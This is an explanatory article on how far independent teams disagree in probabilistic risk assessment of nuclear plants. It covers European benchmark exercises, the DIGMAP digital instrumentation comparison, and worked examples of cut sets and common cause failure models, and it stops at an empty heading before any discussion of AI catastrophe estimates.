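# How far independent teams disagree in probabilistic risk assessment, and what that means for estimates of AI catastrophe

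## What is a probabilistic risk assessment, and how is disagreement between teams measured?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way of calculating how often a plant or system will fail, and what harm would result, from the probabilities that its parts fail. Many countries call it probabilistic safety assessment. Engineers use it where serious accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting them, mainly for nuclear reactors but also for chemical plants. A guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

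Since the early 1980s, research bodies and regulators have asked independent teams to analyze the same reactor system, chemical plant or operator task, then compared their answers. Engineers call these studies benchmark exercises, a term unrelated here to the benchmarks used to test AI models. The answers have often differed by a factor of ten or more. This matters for numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because the people making them also have no past events to count, and reactor analysts have worked on this problem for decades longer.

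### A small example

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid. This is an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation that could lead to an accident. Analysts assign it a frequency, the average number of times it happens per year. Siu and colleagues use 0.05 per year as an illustration, or once every 20 years on average. The other numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

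The analyst draws an event tree that starts at the initiating event, runs forward in time, and branches wherever something can work or fail. Here it has two branch points. The core survives if the emergency cooling system delivers water. If it doesn't, the crew can still save the core by starting a backup supply by hand before the fuel overheats. Core damage occurs only if both the cooling system and the crew fail, so its frequency is 0.05 × P(cooling fails) × P(crew fails).

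The analyst finds P(cooling fails) by drawing a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backward to its causes through "and" and "or" gates. In this plant, two pumps, A and B, draw water through one shared valve. Each pump has its own diesel generator, and one pump is enough to cool the core. Cooling fails if the valve sticks shut or both pumps stop. A pump stops if it or its generator fails.

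The tree then reduces to a list. A cut set, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define it, is any set of component failures and human actions that causes the system to fail. It is minimal if nothing in it is superfluous. With a failure probability of 0.0001 for the valve, 0.002 for each pump and 0.02 for each generator, there are five minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
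| Both generators | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
| Shared valve | 0.0001 |
| Generator A and pump B | 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004 |
| Pump A and generator B | 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004 |
| Both pumps | 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004 |

They add up to 0.000584, slightly more than the exact answer of 0.000582, because adding them counts some overlaps twice. According to a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, the US utilities' research body (EPRI, 2026), this double counting is very small when failure probabilities are below one in a thousand, but it can become significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

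If the crew fails one time in ten, the sequence has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.000584 × 0.1 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or about once in 340,000 years of operation. A full PRA does this for thousands of sequences and adds up their frequencies to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the core.

Two teams might disagree even about a plant this simple. The joint failure of the two generators accounts for more than two thirds of the cooling system's failure probability, and the product 0.02 × 0.02 is right only if the generators fail independently, with no common cause failure (a single cause, such as bad fuel, that stops both). The whole result is also multiplied by the crew's human error probability, so a team that uses 0.01 instead of 0.1 gets a result one tenth as large.

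For hardware, analysts can start from records. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles US plant data, typically from 2006 to 2020 and over longer periods for many of the initiating events. It gives each failure probability or rate as a distribution (beta for failures on demand, gamma for rates), and the NRC uses these distributions in its own plant models. The data cover component failures, equipment out of service for tests or maintenance, some special operating events, and initiating events. They do not cover crew errors during an accident, so analysts have to estimate those probabilities in some other way.

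### Chance and lack of knowledge

Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Whether a particular generator starts tonight is aleatory, while analysts' uncertainty about how often generators of that type fail to start is epistemic. A PRA describes chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty concerns how well it does so. Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty by source into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

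Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the input values. Suppose the 0.02 for the generators came from 20 failures in 1,000 starts. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 0.012 to 0.031, a factor of about 2.5. Both generators take their value from the same records, so an error in it affects both, and the estimated probability of the cut set containing the pair can change by a factor of about 6. Two teams can also count different numbers of failures in the same maintenance logs because, as Drouin and colleagues point out, the logs do not always show whether a fault would have stopped the component from performing its function.

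Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent some part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the rest. The guide's examples include how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once they lose cooling, and which method to use for quantifying operator errors. Analysts usually pick one approach and then test how much the result changes under a different one.

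Completeness uncertainty comes from what the model leaves out. The example above omits fires and earthquakes. An analyst who knows of such a gap can extend the model, or try to show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that the gap is unimportant. Neither remedy works for failure paths that nobody has thought of, so regulators rely on safety margins for those.

Drouin and colleagues describe the methods for parameter uncertainty as fairly mature, while analysts typically handle model and completeness uncertainty less formally. The error band published with a core damage frequency may therefore reflect little more than uncertainty about the parameters. Two competent teams that choose different models can each publish a narrow band, and the bands may not overlap.

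### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents had given "wildly inconsistent results", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. WASH-1400 met fierce criticism, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it.

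Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, an inability to quantify common cause failures, and some questionable statistics. They also found the study's calculations so hard to trace that peer review was very difficult. They judged the logic of event trees and fault trees sound, but one of the group's seven members, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone already showed.

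Lewis said in a broadcast interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed about the uncertainty. Two assessments from the nuclear industry disagreed about how far the study had understated it, though neither defended the error bars as printed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) reports the other industry view, that the bounds were perhaps understated but "not necessarily" greatly so.

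Finding out how far a study's result depends on the team that produced it requires giving the same case to other teams. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, did this in four exercises on realistic problems. They covered, in turn, system reliability, common cause failures, human reliability, and whole accident sequences (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*). The centre wanted to learn the state of the art and the size of the uncertainties. It also hoped to eventually reach consensus procedures, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*.

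### Measures of spread

The simplest measure of disagreement is the highest estimate divided by the lowest. It is easy to understand, and most summaries of benchmark exercises quote it. However, adding a team can widen the range but never narrow it, so the ratio tends to grow with the number of teams even when the teams are no worse.

The standard deviation of the logarithms of the estimates does not grow in this way. Logarithms suit PRA because it mostly involves multiplication. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate ten times too high is as far from the truth as one ten times too low. One unit of log₁₀ is a factor of ten, also called a decade. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.5 means that about two thirds of teams' estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the median.

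On the same assumption, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ teams is

$$E[R_n]=\sigma\,d_n,\qquad d_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-\Phi(x)^n-(1-\Phi(x))^n\right]dx,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The bracket is the probability that the point $x$ lies between the lowest and the highest of $n$ random draws.) For $\sigma=0.5$ this gives:

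| Teams | $d_n$ | Expected range, in decades | Same range as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 | about 4 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.03 | about 11 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 1.54 | about 35 |
| 15 | 3.47 | 1.74 | about 55 |

So an exercise with 15 teams would typically report a ratio five times as large as that of an exercise with 4, even though the teams in both disagree to the same degree.

The formula can also be used in reverse to get a rough standard deviation from the highest-to-lowest ratio. If two exercises each report a ratio of 30, which is 1.48 decades, that suggests a standard deviation of about 0.72 decades for an exercise with 4 teams and about 0.43 for one with 15. This conversion is worth doing before comparing exercises of different sizes, but it depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, and a single extreme outlier will make the result unreliable.

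An exercise with only a few teams can show that disagreement exists, but it gives little information about how large disagreement generally is, whichever measure is used. If 4 teams show a standard deviation of 0.5 decades, the 95% interval for the underlying value runs from about 0.28 to 1.9 decades. With 15 teams and the same standard deviation, it runs from about 0.37 to 0.79 decades.

The measured disagreement also depends on whether teams report a median or a mean. Siu and colleagues work through a plant whose core damage frequency follows a lognormal distribution with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Its median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, but the long upper tail raises its mean to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. If a second team had the same median but put the 5th and 95th percentiles a factor of 3 below and above it, its mean would be only 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the two teams' means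 would differ by a factor of about two despite their identical medians.

Siu and colleagues note that the uncertainty in a single accident sequence can span several orders of magnitude, while the uncertainty in a plant's total is significantly smaller. Teams therefore probably disagree more about a single sequence than about a whole plant, at least where their errors on different sequences partly cancel.

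### Repeatability and accuracy

A small spread shows that a method is repeatable, meaning that independent competent teams get similar results for the same case, but the method may still be inaccurate if its estimates don't match what happens. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, explain the difference with essay marking. Two markers may agree closely on every grade, but showing that the grades reflect what the students know requires an outside measure, such as an exam on the same material.

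Fifteen teams might all estimate the example plant's core damage frequency at 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. If they had all left out fires, and fires caused core damage at ten times that rate, every estimate would be too low by a factor of eleven even though the teams agreed exactly. Teams that learned from the same handbooks and use the same data are especially likely to leave out the same things.

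Disagreement between teams is more informative about their errors than agreement is. If two teams' estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 100, at least one is wrong by a factor of 10 or more, wherever the true value lies. But estimates that are close together could all be wrong by any amount.

Estimates for the most serious accidents mostly can't be checked directly for accuracy, because such accidents are so rare. When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record rules out, at 95% confidence, only frequencies above about one in a hundred per reactor-year. Showing in the same way that the frequency in the example is no higher than 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ would take about a million reactor-years without such an accident.

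## What happened when European teams analysed the same reactor cooling system?

The Joint Research Centre organized its exercises at Ispra, its site in northern Italy. By the mid-1980s its work on reliability and risk evaluation was part of a Reactor Safety Programme that the Council of Ministers had approved in December 1983, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1985). The same programme paid for physical research, such as work on whether debris from a melted core would stay cool, as CORDIS's *Research programme (Euratom, EEC) to be implemented by the Joint Research Centre* records. (CORDIS is the Commission's public database of research projects.)

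The centre's aims of measuring uncertainty and agreeing on common procedures partly conflict. Differences between teams are informative only if the teams work separately, because teams that have compared notes tend to agree. But they have to talk to each other to reach a consensus. An exercise can serve both aims if the teams submit their estimates before they meet, though only those first estimates measure the spread between teams.

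The first of the four, the Systems Reliability Benchmark Exercise, reportedly used the auxiliary feedwater system of Paluel, a French plant with pressurized water reactors. In such a reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the steam generators still need water, and the auxiliary feedwater system supplies it if the normal pumps stop. The system is a good test for analysts because it combines redundant pumps, valves, power supplies and crew actions, but is small enough for one team to model in detail.

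The teams reportedly worked in three stages. Each team first analysed the system with its own model and data, then used a common fault tree with its own data, and finally used the same tree with common data. Poucet's abstract confirms only that the exercise dealt with systems reliability analysis. It doesn't list the participants or give a highest-to-lowest ratio for any stage, so the figures below are invented to show what such a design can reveal.

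### What each stage removes

The example here is the small plant from the previous section, which has two pumps, two diesel generators and one shared valve. Its cooling system fails with a probability of about 0.00058.

Teams given the same drawing of the plant still have to make several decisions before they look up any data, including where the system ends. A team might decide that the generators belong in a separate analysis of the electricity supply and leave them out. That leaves only the valve and the pumps, and the failure probability falls to 0.0001.

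The team also has to define failure. If it counts a generator as working once it has started, the system's failure probability stays at 0.00058. If it requires the generator to run for 24 hours, and generators break down at a rate of 0.001 per hour, each one's failure probability rises by about 0.024, and the system's rises to 0.0022. If the team judged that the core needs water from both pumps instead of one, the system would fail about 4% of the time, 75 times as often as in the original analysis.

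Teams may also model the system at different levels of detail. One may treat a generator as a single block, while another splits it into engine, fuel line, starting battery and circuit breaker. In principle the two models should agree if their data are consistent, but the finer one may include a shared part that the coarser one leaves out, such as a battery that starts both generators. If that battery fails with a probability of 0.0005, it adds a minimal cut set of its own and nearly doubles the result.

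Suppose three teams take part. Team 1 uses the original model but puts the generators' probability of failing to start at 0.012. Team 2 leaves the generators out of its model, although its records would put that probability at 0.031. Team 3 puts it at 0.02 and also requires the generators to run for 24 hours. The common fault tree includes the generators and requires only that they start, and the common data put their probability of failing to start at 0.02.

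| | Free analysis | Common tree, own data | Common tree, common data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.00030 | 0.00030 | 0.00058 |
| Team 2 | 0.00010 | 0.0012 | 0.00058 |
| Team 3 | 0.0022 | 0.00058 | 0.00058 |
| Highest divided by lowest | 21 | 4 | 1 |

The common tree gives every team the same system boundary, definition of failure and level of detail. Here it cuts the ratio from 21 to 4. It also moves Team 2 from the lowest estimate to the highest. Team 2 was pessimistic about generators, but its own model contained none, so its pessimism had no effect until it used the common tree.

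How much of the spread modeling choices and data each seem to explain depends on whether the organizers remove the differences in models or in data first. Dividing 21 by 4 therefore doesn't show that modeling choices account for a factor of about five and data for a factor of four. If the organizers had first given the three teams common data and let them keep their own models, the estimates would have been 0.00058, 0.0001 and 0.0022. The ratio would still have been 21, and data would have appeared not to matter at all.

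There is a simple case where the order doesn't matter. Suppose that a team's modeling choices and its data each multiply its result by some factor, and that the two factors are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale the variances then add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{free}}=\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{data}}.$$

If the standard deviation were 0.5 decades in the free analysis and 0.3 with a common tree, modeling would contribute $\sqrt{0.5^2-0.3^2}=0.4$ decades. The three invented teams violate the assumption behind this subtraction, because a generator's failure probability strongly affects the result in one model and has no effect in another. Real teams probably violate it too, though perhaps less badly, so the subtraction is best treated as a rough guide.

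The last stage is the least informative about risk because every team has the same tree and the same numbers. The only remaining differences come from arithmetic, such as whether a program adds up the cut sets or calculates the exact probability, and that choice makes almost no difference in this plant. Comparing the results is still useful because a large difference would point to a mistake or a faulty program, but close agreement shows only that the teams can do the same calculation.

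### Different values from the same records

Teams that use their "own data" may consult different records, or they may derive different values from the same records. The centre later studied the second possibility separately. In April 1987 the members of EuReDatA, a European association for reliability data, gave the centre the job of organizing a benchmark exercise on data analysis (Besi and Colombo, 1989, *Report on the On-Going EUREDATA Benchmark Exercise on Data Analysis*). The participating organizations estimated reliability parameters from the same raw plant data so that the centre could compare their methods.

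They might disagree because analysts can draw different estimates from the same record. Suppose a generator has started successfully 50 times out of 50. The observed failure rate is zero, but few analysts would put zero in a fault tree. A common Bayesian method adds half a failure and one start to the record, which gives 0.5/51, or about 0.01. A cautious analyst might instead use the highest failure probability that the record doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, which is about 0.06.

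Both numbers come from the same 50 starts, and neither involves a mistake. One is a best estimate and the other is an upper limit, so comparing them as if they were the same thing would be misleading. They differ by a factor of about six for one generator, and about 35 for a cut set that contains two such generators.

So giving every team the same records does not remove all the disagreement over data. To remove the rest, the organizers would have to specify the final values, as in the last stage described above, or specify the estimation method as well as the records.

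### From one system to a whole accident

The centre's second and third exercises each examined a source of disagreement that a study of a single system can cover only briefly. In the second, ten teams studied common cause failures in the auxiliary feedwater system of the German Grohnde reactor (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*). The third, on human reliability, drew fifteen teams from eleven countries (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

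The fourth exercise combined these subjects in the analysis of whole event sequences. According to CORDIS, the UK's Safety and Reliability Directorate planned to apply the techniques used in the common cause and human factors exercises, along with its current methods for event trees and fault trees. It would then report whether existing techniques were adequate and recommend areas for development.

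GRS, the German reactor safety organization, planned to assess a complete event sequence diagram for a European pressurized water reactor by fault tree analysis, using its own software package, RALLY. According to CORDIS, GRS chose this approach because it held that only a complete analysis could correctly describe the dependencies in the total system.

The estimated frequency of the example plant's accident sequence, 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, depends on the assumption that the crew fails to start the backup supply one time in ten, whatever has stopped the cooling system.

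But suppose that the backup needs electricity from one of the same two diesel generators. When both generators have failed, the crew can do nothing, however skilled they are. The most likely cause of cooling failure, with a probability of 0.0004, now leads to core damage every time instead of one time in ten. The frequency becomes

$$0.05\times\left(0.0004+0.000184\times0.1\right)\approx2.1\times10^{-5},$$

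or about seven times as high. (The 0.05 is the yearly frequency of losing the grid, and the 0.000184 is the combined probability of the other four cut sets.)

A team that links the fault trees for the cooling system and the backup will find that both depend on the same generators, but a team that analyzes the two systems separately and multiplies the results will miss this. The two teams' estimates for the accident could differ by a factor of seven even if they agreed on the failure probability of the cooling system and on how often the crew makes a mistake. Agreement in an exercise on a single system is therefore weak evidence that teams would agree about a whole plant.

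GRS wanted to work with the other European participants to derive consensus procedures for analyzing event sequences, rather than develop new ones. It planned to focus on discussing existing procedures with them. Both CORDIS entries state only objectives, so they don't show whether the teams reached a consensus or how far apart their estimates were.

Kraftwerk Union, a reactor manufacturer that took part in the common cause exercise, had already given some reason to doubt that one procedure would suit every case. Its final report, *Benchmark exercise der EG ueber Fehler gemeinsamer Ursache* (1986), concluded that the choice of method depends on the purpose of the analysis and the available data. If so, a consensus procedure would need rules for choosing between methods, and two teams could still apply those rules differently.

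Poucet's 1991 review summarized the main results of all four exercises and discussed how newer methods had addressed the weaknesses and open problems the exercises had revealed. Developers learned from the teams' disagreements what to work on. But the series was not designed to settle whether the newer methods brought teams closer together. Each exercise dealt with a different problem, so a smaller spread in a later one could mean that the problem was easier. A fair test would give the first exercise's system to new teams who used the newer methods and had not seen the earlier answers.

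## Why do shared causes of failure move the result so much?

A PRA gives credit for redundant equipment by multiplying failure probabilities, as in the earlier example of two generators. When common cause failures are possible, that product is far too small. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common cause failure as requiring both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. For example, bad fuel stops both generators only if they run on fuel from the same delivery.

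### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put shared causes into a PRA is the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability $Q$ into two parts. A fraction β of the failures hits every component in the group at once, and the rest hit one component at a time. If the system fails only when all $n$ components fail, its failure probability is roughly

$$P=\beta Q+\left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^n.$$

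A system with four redundant trains (each a complete set of the equipment needed to do the job) fails only if all four fail. If each train fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸. If a tenth of each train's failures come from a shared cause that disables all four (β = 0.1), the probability is 0.001 + 0.009⁴, or about 0.001, which is 100,000 times higher.

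Almost all of the result now comes from the term βQ, which doesn't depend on the number of trains. A fifth train would lower the independent estimate by a factor of 100 but leave the beta-factor estimate almost unchanged. With just two trains, the probability that both fail would be 0.00108, so the third and fourth add very little protection. The result is proportional to β, so a team that chose 0.02 instead of 0.1 would get an answer one fifth as large.

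The effect is milder in the small plant from the earlier sections because it has only two generators. With β = 0.1 for the generators, the probability that both fail rises from 0.0004 to 0.0023, and the probability that the cooling system fails rises from 0.00058 to about 0.0025.

A plant's own records are rarely enough to determine β. If the chance that all four trains fail together is 0.001 per demand, testing them together once a month would produce such a failure about once in 83 years. Analysts therefore use data from many plants, including data from an international exchange that Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) describe in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*.

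### Partial failures and the alpha-factor model

In the beta-factor model a shared cause always takes out the whole group. Real shared causes often stop two trains out of four and spare the others. The alpha-factor model allows for this by giving each size of event its own parameter. In a group of $m$ components, $\alpha_k$ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly $k$ of them. The probability per demand of an event of size $k$ is then

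$$P_k=\alpha_k\,\frac{mQ}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} j\,\alpha_j}.$$

The numerator $mQ$ is the expected number of component failures per demand, and the sum below it is the average number of failures in one event, so the fraction is the number of events per demand.

Suppose the records for groups of four trains contain 1,000 train failures. In 900 cases a train failed alone. The other 100 failures came in 20 pairs, 12 triples and 6 events that stopped all four trains. That makes 938 events, so $\alpha_4$ is 6/938, or 0.0064. A tenth of the train failures are shared, as in the beta-factor example, but few of them belong to events that stopped the whole group. With $Q$ still at 0.01, the models compare as follows:

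| The system fails if | Independent failures | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four trains fail | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 | 0.00024 |
| at least three fail | 0.000004 | 0.0010 | 0.00074 |
| at least two fail | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 |

When all four trains have to fail, the beta-factor model overestimates the chance of system failure by a factor of four, because it treats every shared failure of two or three trains as a failure of all four. But it underestimates that chance when two failures are enough, because it groups the shared failures into 25 large events, while the records contain 38 smaller ones that would each have disabled the system.

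*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRAs for commercial nuclear plants mostly use the alpha-factor model or a similar one called Multiple Greek Letter. The added realism requires more parameters as the group of components grows. A group of four components needs four parameters and has 11 possible combinations of two or more failures. A group of 16 needs 16 parameters, most for events that hardly anyone has observed, and has 65,519 combinations.

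### Ten teams and the Grohnde feedwater system

The ten teams in the Joint Research Centre's second exercise had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures in Grohnde's auxiliary feedwater system. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* reports that they worked on the same problems, which the organizers had defined on the real plant, and then compared and discussed their results. Its abstract gives no figure for the spread, but the arithmetic above indicates how much each of the three steps can contribute to it.

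Identifying the dependence means deciding which components belong in the same group, and this step can matter most. Suppose two of the four trains have pumps from a different manufacturer. One team puts all four trains in a single group with β = 0.1 and gets a probability of 0.001 that all four fail. Another team decides that the two makes share no causes of failure and sets up two groups of two. Each pair then fails with a probability of 0.00108, and both pairs fail together with a probability of 0.0000012. The teams agree on β and on every component's reliability, but their results differ by a factor of about 850. By comparison, switching between the beta-factor and alpha-factor models changed the result by at most a factor of four in the table above, and doubling β only doubles the result.

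When analysts quantify shared causes of failure, they often have to use data from systems with a different number of redundant trains than the one they are studying. In its final report, catalogued in English as *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), Kraftwerk Union identified two types of error in doing so, both of which lead to extremely pessimistic results.

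The invented records show how such pessimism can arise. Shared causes stop any given pair of trains about 6 times in 10,000 demands. An analyst with data only from two-train plants would see that rate and might assume that whatever stops both trains there would stop all four here. That assumption would give an estimate of 0.0006, two and a half times the 0.00024 that the full records support.

### Six models of one digital protection system

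A more recent comparison, called DIGMAP, is much better documented. A working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran it from 2017 to 2021. It covered digital instrumentation and control, the sensors and computers that detect trouble in a reactor and start its safety systems. Plants were replacing analog equipment with digital, and analysts had no internationally agreed way to model the digital equipment. Porthin, Shin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C*. Eight organizations took part, and six built their own PRA models.

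All six teams modeled the same fictional boiling water reactor after a loss of its main feedwater supply. The reactor's protection system has four physically separate divisions, each containing two subsystems, A and B. Within a subsystem, an acquisition unit in each division compares sensor readings with preset limits. Voting units then trigger the safety action if at least two of the four acquisition units signal for it. Either subsystem can trigger the scram, the rapid shutdown of the reactor.

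The teams also received the failure data, such as one failure per 10,000 demands for the application software in a processor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for a communication link. These values are assumptions, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Digital I&C PSA* (2024) tells readers not to use them in real PRAs.

One component shows how little of the final answer comes from such data. Tyrväinen and Porthin (2018) calculated the failure probability of a single communication link for the Finnish team in *Probabilistic risk model of digital reactor protection system*. A daily test finds 80% of the link's hardware failures, and the rest stay hidden until a full test every six months. A failure stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so the failures found by the daily test contribute 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour × 12 hours, or 0.00005, and the rest contribute 10⁻⁶ per hour × 2,190 hours,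 or 0.0022. With a small addition for faults in the test equipment, the total is 0.0023.

The whole protection system fails only if at least three of the four acquisition units' links fail in each subsystem. If links failed independently, the probability would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Five of the six teams put it between 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten billion times as high. These five agreed closely because they all applied the same recommended alpha factors. GRS, the German team, used the beta-factor model and got 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. This higher estimate fits the table above, where the beta-factor model is pessimistic if nearly every component has to fail.

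### How the teams came to agree

The first results were much further apart. Porthin and colleagues attribute this "extreme variability" to how each team grouped redundant components. Some teams would group all processor modules because they are the same product. Others would separate modules that do different jobs, or group only those that process the same signals.

Neither approach is plainly wrong. A team that uses narrow groups may assume too much independence, since a manufacturing defect doesn't depend on what a module is for. Teams that use wide groups ignore real differences in use and add pessimism that is hard to measure. The groups varied so much that the teams could learn nothing about the rest of their modeling, so they agreed to use the same deliberately conservative set of groups.

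They removed other differences as well. At a meeting in January 2019 they decided to share one model of the pumps and valves so that it would not cause variation, as the appendices to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's report record. They settled on common software failure probabilities, and on common parameters for shared hardware failures "to avoid too obvious differences in the results", in the words of Porthin and colleagues. The final estimates therefore measure how far teams differ after they have agreed on the grouping, the parameters and the mechanical model:

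| Team | Basic events in the model | Scram signal fails | Scram signal fails, subsystems independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 2.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ÚJV (Czechia) | 5,857 | 4.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 2.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

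The highest scram-signal estimate is 2.3 times the lowest, and the standard deviation is about 0.15 decades. The level of detail in the models made hardly any difference, because shared failures dominate the result. EDF and VTT left out single failures and still matched KAERI's far larger model to within about 5%.

For the last column, the teams assumed that subsystems A and B share no causes of failure. Disagreement over this assumption had been one of the biggest sources of variation in the first round, and both views had merit. When every team made the assumption, their estimates fell by factors of between about 700 and 3,800. The six teams stayed within a factor of three of each other as long as they all made the same choice, but a team that assumed independence would have differed from one that didn't by a factor of roughly 1,000. This gives some idea of how wide the first-round spread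 could have been.

Core damage frequency varied much less, from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a ratio of only 1.24, because most of it came from the mechanical model that the teams shared. When the subsystems were independent, it fell to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ in every model, almost all of it from that shared model. Subtracting this amount leaves between 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the part the teams modeled separately, a ratio of about 2.2, which is close to the ratio for the scram signal.

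### Groups of 16, and software

Most of the remaining spread came from the analog input modules, which receive the sensor signals. (In Porthin and colleagues' paper, "AI" stands for "analog input", not artificial intelligence.) One group contains 16 of these modules, and no PRA software could handle all the combinations in an alpha-factor group that large, so each team had to find a workaround.

NRG and ÚJV used a simplification built into their software, which merges every combination of four or more failures into one event and counts it as a failure of the whole group. But the protection system is lost only if at least six of the 16 modules fail, and most combinations of six are not enough. EDF and VTT worked through the combinations in spreadsheets and kept only those that matter. KAERI merged the modules into eight pairs and adjusted the alpha factors to match. This is an approximation,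 but it gave nearly the same answer. GRS set up two groups of eight and applied the beta-factor model.

NRG and ÚJV got about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for losing the system through these modules, while the other four teams got between 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. This shortcut accounts for more than half of NRG's total.

The teams also interpreted the software data differently. Most applied the given failure probability to each software module, but ÚJV treated it as a total and divided it among the modules, which lowered its result. If NRG and ÚJV had used VTT's figure for the analog input modules, NRG's total would have dropped to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, in line with EDF, KAERI and VTT. ÚJV's would have dropped to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, the lowest of the six. The ratio of highest to lowest would still have been 2.3, because ÚJV's high estimate for hardware failures had been offsetting its low estimate for software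 failures.

GRS and VTT are an even clearer case of offsetting differences. Their totals differ by a factor of only 1.35, but software causes about two thirds of the failures in VTT's model and about 3% in GRS's. Most teams set β for software at or near 1, reasoning that identical copies contain identical faults. GRS used much smaller values. β could arguably be below 1, because copies that run in different subsystems process different functions and may not simultaneously meet the conditions that trigger a fault. But nobody could say how far below, and Porthin and colleagues acknowledge that full dependence is hard to challenge. An engineer trying to make this system safer would start with the software on VTT's analysis and with the hardware on GRS's, even though the two totals are close.

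### Mistakes that the comparison exposed

The teams could see such differences only because they broke each total into contributions, such as joint failures of the processor modules, and compared them one by one. They used VTT's figures as the reference and looked for an explanation wherever another team's value differed by a factor of two. The comparison depended on shared naming conventions for the events, because the models were otherwise too different to match up.

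Some discrepancies were artifacts of the comparison. The teams had exchanged only their 100 largest minimal cut sets, and KAERI's list included no joint failures of the sub-racks that power the modules, so these failures appeared to contribute nothing to KAERI's result.

Others were problems in the models. The teams found a misread unit in the reliability data and corrected a parameter of the testing scheme, a calculation of failures involving many components, and an overly conservative grouping of failure modes. After these corrections, according to Porthin and colleagues, the results differed only because of deliberate choices of method. They recommend building a second, independent model, even a simplified one, when a plant is being designed or licensed. A team working alone would not have seen the factor-of-two discrepancy that prompted the search for these problems.

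The comparison could not test the inputs that all six teams shared. The parameters for shared hardware failures came essentially from experience with analog equipment, and those for large groups were extrapolated and probably pessimistic. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures still make these systems' reliability difficult to quantify.

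### The follow-up exercise

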